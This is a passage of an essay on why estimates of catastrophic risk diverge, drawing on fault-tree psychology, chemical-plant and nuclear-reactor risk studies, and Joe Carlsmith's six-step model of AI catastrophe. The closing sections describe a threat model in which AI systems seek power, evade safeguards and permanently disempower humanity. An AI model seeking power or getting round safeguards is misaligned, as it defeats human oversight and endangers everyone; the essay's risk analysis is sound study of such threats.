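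Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that laboratory work on modified influenza viruses starts a pandemic, one by Lipsitch and Inglesby and the other by Fouchier. The estimates differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, even though both use the same model and it has only two events to assess. The model combines the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus with the chance that biosecurity then fails. Fouchier argued that estimates from past accidents should allow for improving safety standards, so people can draw different estimates from the same records.

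Multiplication also affects the shape of the spread. A sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, or bell curve. If log P is such a sum, P has a lognormal distribution, which looks like a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and can cover many orders of magnitude. titotal therefore finds it unsurprising that estimates of extinction risk vary so widely. But this argument depends on the errors being independent. If each person consistently leans high or low, the shape of the spread depends mostly on how those leanings vary from person to person, and they need not follow a bell curve.

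No step can have a probability above 1, so the product can't exceed 1 either, and adding a step can lower it but never raise it. An analyst who gives each of six steps a probability of 0.95 gets 74%, while one who gives each 0.01 gets one in a trillion. A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so it fits the estimates only if most of them lie well below 1.

If someone thinks that survival, rather than catastrophe, depends on several conditions all being met, the same multiplication pushes their P(doom) up. If each of six conditions has a probability of 0.7, the chance of catastrophe is 88%. If each has a probability of 0.1, it is 99.9999%. The two estimates of survival differ by five orders of magnitude, but the estimates of catastrophe would almost coincide on a logarithmic plot.

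OR gates don't multiply disagreement. Suppose two analysts consider ten independent routes to disaster, and one gives each route a 1% chance while the other gives each 10%. Their totals are about 10% and 65%, so they differ by a factor of ten on each route but by less than seven on the total. If both analysts list the same independent routes, their totals can't differ by a larger factor than their estimates for the route they disagree about most.

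### Safeguards that fail together

Analysts can agree on the probability of each individual failure in a fault tree and still differ enormously about the result, because they disagree about whether the failures are independent. If four safeguards each fail once in a thousand demands and their failures are independent, the chance that all four fail together is (10⁻³)⁴ = 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion.

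Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a single cause that disables all four, such as a fire or a shared manufacturing defect. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It happens in 0.1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴ of demands. The remaining independent failures add less than one in a trillion, so the total probability is almost exactly 1 in 10,000, which is 100 million times the estimate without a shared cause.

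Adding a fifth safeguard of the same kind would make the first result a thousand times smaller and leave the second unchanged. Whether a common cause exists therefore matters much more than the exact share of failures it causes. If one analyst attributes a tenth of failures to it and another a hundredth, their results differ only by a factor of ten.

A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama showed how one event can damage several safety systems at once. The cables controlling these systems ran close together, and the fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, *Facts vs. Fears*, 1980). Wellock describes a dispute over reactor shutdown systems that was partly about whether to count such common causes.

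Steps in a chain can also depend on one another. If six steps each have a probability of 0.1 and are independent, the chance that they all happen is one in a million. But if the same circumstances bring about all six, the chance could be as high as 10%, and if some of them rule each other out, it is zero. The six separate probabilities aren't enough to calculate the answer. Beard and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for such cases. These attach a table of conditional probabilities to every event, so they can represent dependence and common causes better than fault trees. But the analyst has to supply more numbers, and when evidence is scarce the results depend heavily on the probabilities the analyst starts with.

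### Branches that nobody drew

A fault tree can also give too low a probability because the analyst has left out some ways to fail. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked participants to divide 100 cases of a car failing to start among the branches of a fault tree. Some participants saw a tree with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Others saw the same tree without three of the named branches.

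Participants who allowed for the missing causes should have moved those failures to "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues give the average shares, which they compare with the answers of people who had seen the full tree:

| Participants | Branches removed | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | "Other" if nothing was overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
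| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Garage mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved only 16% of the missing share to "other" in the first case and 28% in the second. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved 41%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh. But only 13 mechanics judged the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the difference between them and the students may be partly chance. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start.

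Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may not think of causes the tree leaves out. They may be unsure which causes belong under which heading, and so put some of the missing causes under a remaining branch. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The last explanation would not apply to analysts who draw their own trees, but the first would, because they can't include a cause that hasn't occurred to them.

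Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two separate branches. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published support theory, a general theory built around this effect, which psychologists call unpacking. According to the theory, people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event itself. Breaking "an accident" down into fires, falls and drownings tends to raise the total probability people assign to it, even though the event is the same.

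The person who draws a fault tree can push the estimate up or down. Listing more routes to a disaster tends to raise it, while listing more steps that must all happen tends to lower it. Omitted routes matter most when the listed ones look very improbable. If the listed routes add up to one in a million and someone has overlooked a route with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the estimate is about a thousand times too low.

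### Seven teams, one ammonia plant

Analysts of industrial plants have failure statistics that forecasters of extinction lack, so their results should agree much better. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this by having separate teams analyse the same ammonia storage facility, in an exercise completed in 1987. A second exercise on an ammonia plant, called ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 with seven teams, including the British safety regulator and several research institutes. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares the seven teams' results.

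No two teams looked for hazards in the same way. All of them found the most severe accidents, but each team also had scenarios that others had missed, according to a shorter paper by Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*. The organisers therefore gave every team the same list of accidents. Six teams estimated how many times a year each accident would happen, while the seventh only counted the barriers that would have to fail.

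The organisers then found that the teams had made different assumptions about the plant. For one pipe, the length analysed ranged from 10 metres to a kilometre. They asked the teams to recalculate with the same pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries. The ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest changed as follows:

| Accident | First round | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
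| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch distribution pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
| Truck's loading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Ship's loading arm breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 615 |
| Rupture of a ship's tank | 248 | 248 |
| Catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Much of the disagreement about pipes disappeared, because the teams had in effect been answering different questions. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as basically one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's loading arm. That description is a little generous, because estimates for the last three accidents in the table also differ by more than two orders of magnitude, and the disagreement about the truck's tank grew.

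The truck's loading arm shows how unpacking can affect professionals' risk estimates. One team split the accident into four possible causes: the arm breaking, the truck moving by accident, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. Failure statistics existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Without that team, the highest estimate would have been 40 times the lowest instead of 14,000 times. Lauridsen and colleagues call the team's figure exceptionally pessimistic, but it may have included real causes that the others overlooked, and the comparison alone can't show who was right.

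One team gave the highest figure for nine of the eleven accidents in the first round and for seven after the recalculation. If the six teams had differed only by chance, each would have given the highest figure for about two accidents per round. A tendency to assume the worst could produce this pattern, and its effects would add up over a long chain instead of cancelling out.

Even so, the six teams largely agreed on which accidents were the most and least likely. Similarly, when members of the public lowered their estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude, AI's share of the total barely changed. Comparing dangers seems easier than putting a number on any one of them. The teams also generally differed less about the physical consequences of accidents than about their frequencies. Their estimates of how far the lethal zone would extend from a ruptured pressurised tank ranged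 from 570 to 3,800 metres, a factor of seven.

Each team's own error range would have understated how much the teams disagreed. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which the teams' error ranges were much narrower than the differences between their estimates.

### Whether long chains bias estimates downward

Critics of multi-step forecasts often cite Nate Silver's 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver, an American election forecaster, listed six stages Trump would have to survive, gave him a 50% chance of surviving each, and arrived at about 2% (0.5⁶ is 1.6%). Trump won the nomination, and Silver later acknowledged that the estimate had been far too low.

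One success doesn't prove a 2% forecast wrong, but the method has an identifiable flaw. titotal thinks the most likely mistake was neglecting the correlation between stages. Surviving one stage is evidence of strength, which should raise the estimate for the next. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, with a 40% chance. His chance of surviving the first stage is then exactly 50%:

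0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5.

But his chance of surviving all six is

0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.11,

or 11%, seven times the figure from multiplying six halves. After he had survived five stages, his chance of surviving the sixth would be 87%.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. Forecasters make it worse when they avoid probabilities close to 1. A forecaster who gives ten steps 0.9 each, when 0.99 would be right, gets 35% instead of 90%. The number of steps is also partly arbitrary. Splitting a step with a probability of 0.5 into two should give two steps of about 0.7, but someone who gives every uncertain step 0.5 will halve the result each time they add one. A chain also omits any route to the outcome that skips one of its steps.

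These are reasons to check a chain, for example by estimating two adjacent steps together and comparing the result with the product of their separate estimates. They don't show that forecasters should avoid chains. titotal points out that events requiring several significant steps are less likely than events requiring one or two. Forecasters who ignored this would have overestimated the chances of earlier candidates, such as Herman Cain, whose popularity was brief.

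Breaking an estimate into steps also helps people find where they disagree. In ASSURANCE, the team with the highest estimate for the 10-inch pipe assumed that it was in use for 8,000 hours a year, and the team with the lowest assumed about 20 hours, which accounts for much of the 20,000-fold gap. Nobody could have found this if each team had given only one figure for the whole plant. Suppose two analysts each multiply the probabilities of six steps. If they agree on 0.7 for five steps, but one gives the last step 0.7 and the other gives it 0.1, they get 12% and 1.7%, and they know which step to investigate. If they instead differ by a factor of seven on every step, settling one step removes only a sixth of the gap in orders of magnitude. They would do better to look for a more general difference that affects all six answers.

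## How experts disagreed about reactor accidents and what the record showed

Long before anyone published a P(doom), nuclear engineers' estimates for one kind of reactor failure differed by more than eleven orders of magnitude, about as much as the superforecasters' estimates for AI extinction. The engineers also had almost no past cases to go by. Over the following decades of operation, several reactor cores melted, others came close, and some of the estimates proved impossible to defend.

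Engineers usually state these probabilities per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year. At a rate of 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, a country with 100 reactors would have an accident every ten years on average.

### One in a million

The most influential early figure for the probability of a reactor disaster was one in a million, and people were using it before anyone had calculated it. In 1950, safety advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, were worried about the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford in Washington state. Wellock reports that they would have dropped their concerns if someone could show that the probability of a disaster was only one in a million.

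General Electric (GE), which ran Hanford for the government, tried to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster. In 1953 its head of statistics there proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions, estimating the probability of each and combining the results. GE gave up eight months later. Bartel (2016) explains in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that the staff couldn't think of every way a reactor might fail, and the failure records didn't suit the method. The statisticians and engineers also didn't know each other's fields.

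In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory studied the worst case for Congress in a report known as WASH-740. The laboratory estimated that an accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage if a reactor lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. The Atomic Energy Commission had to rely on a poll of experts for the probability, which they put at around one in a million per reactor-year. The commission admitted that nobody knew the exact value or ever would.

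Bartel adds that some of the experts refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that one could be found. The people with the strongest doubts therefore had no influence on the published figure. Those who answered agreed with each other, but they had no accidents to learn from, and one in a million was what the AEC's advisers had asked to hear seven years earlier.

Congress requested an update in 1964, hoping that newer safety systems would give a milder result. But reactors had grown, and the worst case was now perhaps 45,000 deaths. To put that figure in context, the AEC hired Planning Research Corporation to estimate the probability of a major accident. From the short operating record, the contractor concluded that major accidents would happen at most once every 500 reactor-years. The record was too short to show a much lower rate, even if reactors had been perfectly safe.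 But the limit offered little reassurance, since it allowed for two major accidents a year among 1,000 reactors.

Another estimate, which Bartel attributes to the same contractor, combined judgement, failure data and block diagrams of the reactor's systems. It put the accident rate between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. On average, a single reactor would have one accident every 100 million years at the higher rate, and one in about 700,000 times the age of the universe at the lower rate. The AEC's staff considered these estimates useless, and the AEC never published the update.

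The two results don't contradict each other, because 1 in 500 is only an upper limit and the calculated rate is below it. But the limit, which came from a count of operating years, is more than thirteen orders of magnitude higher than the rate calculated from the reactor's parts. The AEC already suspected that common-cause failures, which disable several safeguards at once, accounted for much of the uncertainty in the calculated figures.

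### Failing to shut down

Until 1966, regulators counted on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity, whatever happened inside. They then realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through it. GE argued for making the emergency cooling so redundant that a meltdown would not be credible, and an AEC task force agreed. From then on, safety depended much more on how often the emergency systems would fail.

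One of these systems stops the chain reaction by driving control rods into the core, which engineers call a scram. The reactor needs a scram after routine disturbances, such as a loss of the water supply to its boilers. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, argued that scrams would fail far more often than people assumed. He expected about one disturbance per reactor per year and one failed scram per thousand attempts, so with 1,000 reactors a failure could happen every year.

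GE put the probability of failure at 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about 1 in 400 trillion. The AEC's staff used about 10⁻³, which is 11.6 orders of magnitude higher. The NRC, which took over the AEC's regulatory work, later counted about ten such disturbances a year at each reactor. At that rate, the staff's figure implies one failure per reactor every 100 years, and GE's implies one every 42 trillion years.

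GE could hardly have reached such a small number except by multiplying the failure rates of redundant parts as if they failed independently. Epler allowed for an electrical fire or a shared manufacturing defect that would disable all the backups together. Such a defect had already disabled the scram relays at a reactor in West Germany.

General Electric (1978) reminded regulators that in March 1971 it had produced a study of common-mode failures in electrical systems. A scram system also has hydraulic and mechanical parts, and such a study can only cover causes that analysts think of.

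Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called GE's estimate "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". According to Wellock, experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Most of the eleven orders of magnitude therefore came from GE, which sold reactors, and the remaining experts' estimates spanned only two. A few very low answers also accounted for much of the range in the XPT.

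The argument led the AEC's staff to set an informal safety goal that the probability of a major accident should be no more than one in a million (10⁻⁶) a year, and that of any single route to one no more than 10⁻⁷. Nobody could check whether a reactor met the goal, since even 1,000 reactors would need about 10,000 years to produce one event at a rate of 10⁻⁷. In 1978 an NRC task force relaxed the goal for shutdown failures to 10⁻⁶. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the industry, writes in *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* that changing the goal without a way to measure performance did little to settle the debate. It also mentions an article that proposed leaving actual scram failures out of the reliability statistics.

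### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. About 60 people worked on the project for three years, at a cost of around $4 million. They analysed two plants in detail, one of each main American reactor type. The NRC published the results in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400.

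Rasmussen's team started from an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and drew an event tree of what could follow, with branches for whether each safety system worked. They used fault trees to estimate how often each system would fail, from data on pumps, pipes and valves and from estimates of operator and maintenance errors. They then multiplied the probabilities along each branch to get the probability of that sequence. As an example with invented numbers, if a pipe broke once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling then failed once in 100 cases, this sequence would melt the core once in 100,000 reactor-years. The team added up the probabilities of the sequences that ended in a melted core and got about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

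This surprised Rasmussen himself. In May 1973, before he had done much work on fault trees, he had told the commissioners that a meltdown with serious health effects had a probability of one in a million. Wellock describes that figure as more judgement than method. Small leaks, human error and common-cause failures also turned out to contribute more to the risk than the rupture of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on.

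The new figure was 50 times the old figure of one in a million, but the two describe different events, which makes the gap less damning. WASH-740's experts had considered an accident in which the containment failed and thousands of people died. WASH-1400's figure covered all core melts, most of which were expected to harm almost nobody outside the plant. To estimate deaths, Rasmussen's team considered 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and nearby population. They put the probability of an accident killing at least 1,000 people soon afterwards at 1 in 100 million per reactor-year, which is 100 times lower than the poll's figure.

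The public mostly learned about the second result. In the executive summary, the NRC compared 100 reactors with air crashes, dam failures and hurricanes, and concluded that the reactors were as likely as a meteor to kill 1,000 people. James Ramey, an AEC commissioner who strongly supported nuclear power, had asked for such comparisons. The comparisons set a calculated probability for reactors beside risks measured from long records, and left out deaths from cancer years after an accident. The summary gave the uncertainty in the reactor probabilities as a factor of five in either direction.

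About 90 organisations and individuals had sent some 1,800 pages of comments on the draft. Rasmussen's team responded by tripling the probability of some sequences involving a failed shutdown, according to the NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975). The team also added fires like the one at Browns Ferry in March 1975. After these and other corrections, the total moved only from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. This small change is little evidence that the total was right, since tripling a small item in a sum hardly affects the result.

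### Agreement that the margin was too small

Criticism continued, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including earlier critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method and recommended using it more widely, but they could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure that the error margins were "greatly understated", but couldn't say by how much.

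Lewis and colleagues had found errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team had given operators no credit for improvising, as the staff at Browns Ferry had done to save the plant, and had often chosen cautious values out of regulatory habit, both of which made the estimate too high. But the team had also probably missed some accident sequences and had treated common-cause failures inadequately, which would have made it too low. Lewis and colleagues were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed. They had no way to weigh these errors against each other.

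In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. A few days later, guests on the *Nuclear Reactors* episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report drew opposite conclusions from the same review, whose wider margin of error gave neither side a reason to change its mind. Henry Kendall, a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, said that the review had demolished the claim that reactors were proven safe. John Taylor, a vice president of the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, thought that further use of the methods would show nuclear power to be safer than the alternatives. Lewis himself said that reactors were no less safe than people had thought, but that their safety was less clear.

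EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, thought the reviewers could have gone further. Based on its own comparison, it argued that WASH-1400 could have understated the probability by a factor of less than four, and had most likely overstated it by a factor of 12. Applying those factors to the headline figure of 1 in 20,000 gives a range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 240,000. But EPRI agreed with the industry's critics that the original error margins, which mattered most to anyone using the figure, were too small. It judged them too small by a factor of 13.

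A later article, *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), used operating experience to defend the factor of four. That experience included the US Navy's reactors, which Lewis and colleagues had doubted were relevant to power plants, so how reassuring the record was depended on which reactors were counted.

### Three Mile Island and the near-misses

On 28 March 1979, two months after the NRC's retreat, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A maintenance error kept the backup pumps from delivering water. A relief valve opened as designed and then stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. Coolant escaped for hours. The operators misread the situation and turned off pumps they needed, and part of the core melted. The containment kept in most of the radioactivity.

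The Three Mile Island accident revived WASH-1400's reputation. The report's list of dangers had proved more useful than its estimate of the total risk. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as leading causes of meltdowns, and had expected many meltdowns to do little harm outside the plant. The team had not predicted this particular sequence of failures, and the plants it analysed had a different design.

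The accident made higher estimates of the total meltdown rate more credible but did not establish any of them. American power reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years during the 1970s. The chance of at least one meltdown in that time would have been about 0.2% at EPRI's preferred rate of 1 in 240,000 per reactor-year, about 2% at 1 in 20,000, and almost 20% at 1 in 2,000.

The NRC wanted more evidence than a single accident could provide. Following a recommendation from Lewis and colleagues, it commissioned a search for near-misses. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, screened 19,400 reports of incidents from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 in which part of an accident sequence had occurred. For each, they estimated the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. In essence, an incident with a 1 in 1,000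 chance of ending in severe core damage counts as a thousandth of an accident, while Three Mile Island counts as a whole one:

accident rate ≈ sum of the probabilities of core damage ÷ reactor-years.

They estimated 1.7 × 10⁻³ to 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, or between 1 in 590 and 1 in 220, which is 34 to 90 times the WASH-1400 estimate. Three Mile Island accounted for about half of their estimate. Much of the rest came from the Browns Ferry fire and an incident at the Rancho Seco plant in California, where a mishap with a light bulb cut off power to important instruments.

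William Cottrell, who directed the centre where Minarick and Kukielka worked, warned in the preface that the result could be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of ten to a hundred. But many of the failure rates for individual systems were within a factof ten of those in WASH-1400. The two studies' estimates differed much more on how often failures combine into an accident than on how often single systems fail.

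An industry team from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations soon responded, concluding in September 1982 that the rate was 30 times too high, which would put it between 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 6,700. Its estimate was lower, according to *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), because the team gave operators more credit for coping with emergencies, rejected some of the incidents as irrelevant, and assumed that repairs made after past accidents would work. The team also counted reactor-years up to 1982 but no incidents from after 1979.

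That last step is hard to justify, because adding operating years without looking for incidents in them automatically lowers the rate. The assumption about repairs is more reasonable. If a plant has fixed the fault that caused an accident, the accident is weaker evidence about the plant's future. But it still shows that reactors can contain serious unnoticed faults, and repairing one leaves the others in place. If analysts exclude every failure once its cause is known, the record will look good however many failures there were.

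Minogue, who directed the NRC's research, compared the estimates. After the criticism, Minarick and Kukielka's organisations had lowered their estimate only slightly, to between 1.3 × 10⁻³ and 3.5 × 10⁻³. Published risk studies of individual plants averaged about 3 × 10⁻⁴. Minogue considered the two sets of estimates compatible if Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco were left out. That is a large exclusion, because those three were the most serious events on the list. A preliminary analysis of 1980 and 1981 gave about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is close to the plant studies, but it covered only two years of data.

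### The shutdown dispute meets the evidence

Operating experience also began to show how often emergency shutdowns, or scrams, fail. On 28 June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry tried to shut down a GE-designed reactor, but 76 of its 185 control rods did not fully insert, and it took several attempts to get them all in. Water had collected in a tank that had to be empty for the rods to move. The fault was hydraulic, so a study of electrical common causes would not have found it.

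On 25 February 1983, at the Salem plant in New Jersey, the automatic system signaled an emergency shutdown, but neither of two redundant circuit breakers opened. An operator shut the reactor down by hand within about half a minute. Investigators discovered that the automatic shutdown had also failed three days earlier, and that no one had noticed because an operator had shut the reactor down manually at almost the same moment. Both breakers had the same kind of trip device, and the plant had maintained both poorly.

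A rough count is enough to judge the old estimates. By early 1983, American power reactors had run for about 700 reactor-years. At ten disturbances per reactor-year, they would have needed to scram about 7,000 times. There were three known failures, a rate of about 1 in 2,000. The staff's estimate of 1 in 1,000 was within a factor of about two of that rate, which also lies inside the international experts' range. If GE's figure had been right, the chance of even one failure in 7,000 attempts would have been about 1 in 60 billion. The definitions don't match perfectly, since Browns Ferry was a partial failure and operators shut Salem down manually, but no plausible adjustment would explain a difference of eleven orders of magnitude between GE's figure and the observed rate.

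Optimists had looked at the record too. EPRI disagreed with Lewis and colleagues about shutdown failures. *Anticipated transients without scram*, an article in *Nuclear Safety*, reported that models built from component data predicted more failures than had happened, and concluded that such failures added almost nothing to the total risk. A failed scram, or emergency shutdown, does not necessarily damage the core, so the added risk can be small even if scrams fail once in 2,000 attempts. The precursor analysts gave the Browns Ferry failure of 1980 only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of ending in severe core damage. By then the two sides were arguing about what happens after a failed scram, and in 1984 the NRC ended the regulatory dispute by requiring additional protection.

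### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the count since

The reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded in 1986. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted. With Three Mile Island, that makes three accidents and five destroyed cores in a little over 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide, or one accident per 6,700 reactor-years and one core per 4,000. Here are the main estimates side by side:

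| Basis | Core melt or severe core damage, per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| WASH-1400, 1975 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Minarick and Kukielka, incidents of 1969–79 | 1 in 590 to 1 in 220 |
| The same, divided by the industry's factor of 30 | 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 6,700 |
| Average of plant studies, 1983 | about 1 in 3,300 |
| Incidents of 1980–81, preliminary | about 1 in 4,000 |
| World record, counting accidents | about 1 in 6,700 |
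| World record, counting reactors | about 1 in 4,000 |

All of these lie within a factor of 100 of one another, whereas the range the AEC was considering in the 1960s spanned thirteen orders of magnitude.

Three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. By the usual statistical formula, they are compatible with any rate from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 per reactor-year, a range that includes WASH-1400's figure of 1 in 20,000. At that rate, the world should have had about one accident by now, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. Counting five separate reactors lowers the chance to 0.4%, but that treats the three meltdowns at Fukushima as independent, when one tsunami caused them all. Chernobyl's reactor was also a Soviet design without a Western-style containment, and Rasmussen had studied only American plants. The United States has had one meltdown in about 5,000 reactor-years,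 which would be unremarkable at 1 in 20,000.

The highest estimates fared worse than WASH-1400. American reactors have run for more than 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. At the rate Minarick and Kukielka calculated for the 1970s, there would have been between 8 and 20 meltdowns. Either the rate was too high from the start or the changes after 1979 made reactors much safer, and probably both are true. The number of accidents can't show how much each contributed.

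Robert Budnitz served on Lewis's committee, which could not decide whether the estimates were high or low. Some 40 years after WASH-1400, he concluded that its frequencies were "more or less right", as Bartel records. The worldwide count broadly supports him, to within a factor of about five. But the count can't test the estimated rate of accidents that quickly kill 1,000 people. That rate, 1 in 100 million per reactor-year, is 5,000 times lower than the rate of meltdowns, and the factor of 5,000 still depends on models of containment, weather and evacuation.

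Four developments did most to narrow the range of estimates, though some were more informative than others. Years of operating experience ruled out the extreme estimates, because no one could defend 10⁻¹⁵ after several failures or 1 in 200 after decades without a meltdown. Data on components gave analysts common starting values. Near-misses provided many more cases than accidents did, but how much they counted depended on judgements about what would have happened next. Shared models also brought results closer together, but this agreement is weaker evidence because analysts who use the same methods can repeat the same mistakes. German analysts, for example, got similar results to Rasmussen's when they applied his techniques to a plant at Biblis.

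Experts still disagree about particular plants and about what the models leave out. The Union of Concerned Scientists cites Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, then revised this to twice as likely. The revision may have corrected real errors, but it also moved the result closer to what everyone expected of identical plants. Fires, floods and earthquakes remain harder to assess than pump failures, and the NRC later used expert panels for some of these questions, including in its 1990 successor to WASH-1400.

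### What carries over to AI

The reactor dispute gives good reason to distrust extremely low probabilities that depend on assuming many safeguards would fail independently. GE's estimate failed because one overlooked cause could defeat all the backups, and the same objection applies to an AI expert who gets 1 in 100 billion this way. It applies less to someone who gives a very low figure for 2030 because they doubt that a sufficiently capable AI will exist by then.

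High estimates also deserve some suspicion, particularly when they assume that a bad period will continue. Operators and regulators reacted to Three Mile Island, and the accident rate of the 1970s did not continue. Some LEAP forecasters expect smaller AI disasters to prompt protective rules in the same way. The reactor record supports this expectation to the extent that smaller AI disasters come before larger ones and leave time to react.

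Until experts had data on reactor accidents, their agreement was a poor guide to whether they were right. The experts polled in 1957 closely agreed on a number that had no basis, while the staff and consultants who disagreed with GE were nearly right. Likewise, a narrow range of P(doom) estimates would not be reassuring on its own.

Much of what eventually helped the engineers is missing for AI. They had hundreds of similar reactors that ran for decades, and they could count how often parts failed. AI systems change from year to year, so last year's failure rate may not apply to the next system. Unlike a valve, a capable AI with harmful aims might also look for ways around a safeguard. Engineers could count meltdowns because people survived them, but no one would be left to record human extinction.

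Near-misses look like the most promising substitute, since AI systems already cause incidents that researchers can collect. But Minarick and Kukielka could count an incident as a fraction of an accident only because engineers broadly agreed on which remaining systems could have prevented a core melt. For AI, researchers would have to estimate how likely each incident was to become a catastrophe, and the people who now disagree about P(doom) would disagree about those estimates too.

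## Step-by-step models of AI catastrophe

Many people who give a P(doom) never show how they reached it, so critics can't check their reasoning. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, broke his estimate into six steps. A dozen reviewers then gave their own estimates, most of them using the same six steps. Their overall estimates differ by a factor of almost four million, and comparing their answers step by step shows where much of the difference comes from.

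### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith considered one kind of disaster, in which people lose control of AI systems that then permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Such systems would have to outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking. They would also have to make plans to achieve objectives and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the future humanity could realistically have. That could happen without extinction, so he and the XPT forecasters were estimating the probabilities of different events.

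| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Carlsmith's main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | AI may progress more slowly |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of specialised tools may do the work instead |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Training may remove most power-seeking, and testing may expose the rest |
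| 4. Some of them seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller incidents may prompt a response first |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | People may contain the problem even then |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The future these systems create might be a good one |

Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. This makes it legitimate to multiply them even if the steps depend on one another, as long as the forecaster really does rethink the later steps in the light of the earlier ones:

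0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't involve every step. He warns readers not to rely on the number. When he used low and high values for the steps, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

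In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the steps. Raising steps 3 and 5 from 40% to 57% each would be enough to double the total, though few readers would see that as a change of opinion.

### Where the reviewers differ

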